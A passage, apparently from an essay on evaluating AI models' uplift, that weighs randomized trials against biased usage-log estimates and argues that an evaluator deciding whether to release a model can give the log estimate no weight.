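A company could invite users to attempt a harmless proxy task and randomly choose which of them get a new model. At the running example's success rates, having 2,000 people in each group would reduce the standard error from 8.5 percentage points to about 1.3. The analysis should compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they used the model.

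Such a study is as large as a log comparison but avoids self-selection into access. However, it measures uplift over the models people already have, so it would complement a trial with a no-AI control group.

An evaluator can also use the randomness in a model's answers as a narrower experiment. The method in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* could help measure, for example, whether more detailed answers lead to more success at a harmless task. The estimate would include the effect of anything else that tends to accompany detail in that model's answers, such as length or confidence.

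### The case for ignoring the logs' estimate of uplift

An evaluator could use the logs in all these ways and still give L no weight. With k = 1, including L improves accuracy only if the log bias is below about 12 points, and the running trial can't establish that. Without an outside limit on the bias, L can't safely shorten the confidence interval either. Every choice about the comparison group, the adjustment and the weighting rule also gives a developer another chance to influence the result. If the decision depends on the trial's upper limit, the evaluator loses little by leaving L out.

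Fernández-Loría and Provost give the best argument against this. A decision may depend only on whether an effect exceeds a threshold, so a biased estimate can be good enough. If the true uplift is 30 points and the logs give 40, a company whose threshold is below 30 still correctly adds safeguards. They tested this on 7,700 benchmark data sets and found that confounded data sometimes supports decisions as good as those from an experiment, or better, because the larger sample reduces noise.

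They consider many separate decisions, such as which customers should see an advertisement, and some mistakes are tolerable if the overall result improves. An evaluator instead makes a single decision about whether to release a model. If the true uplift is 12 points, an estimate of 25 from the logs will lead to the wrong decision, however many records the logs contain.

An evaluator who gives L no weight can still report it. In the running example, the evaluator could act now on the trial's upper limit of 26 points and use the 13-point discrepancy as a reason to recruit more experienced people for the next trial, in case the model helps them more.
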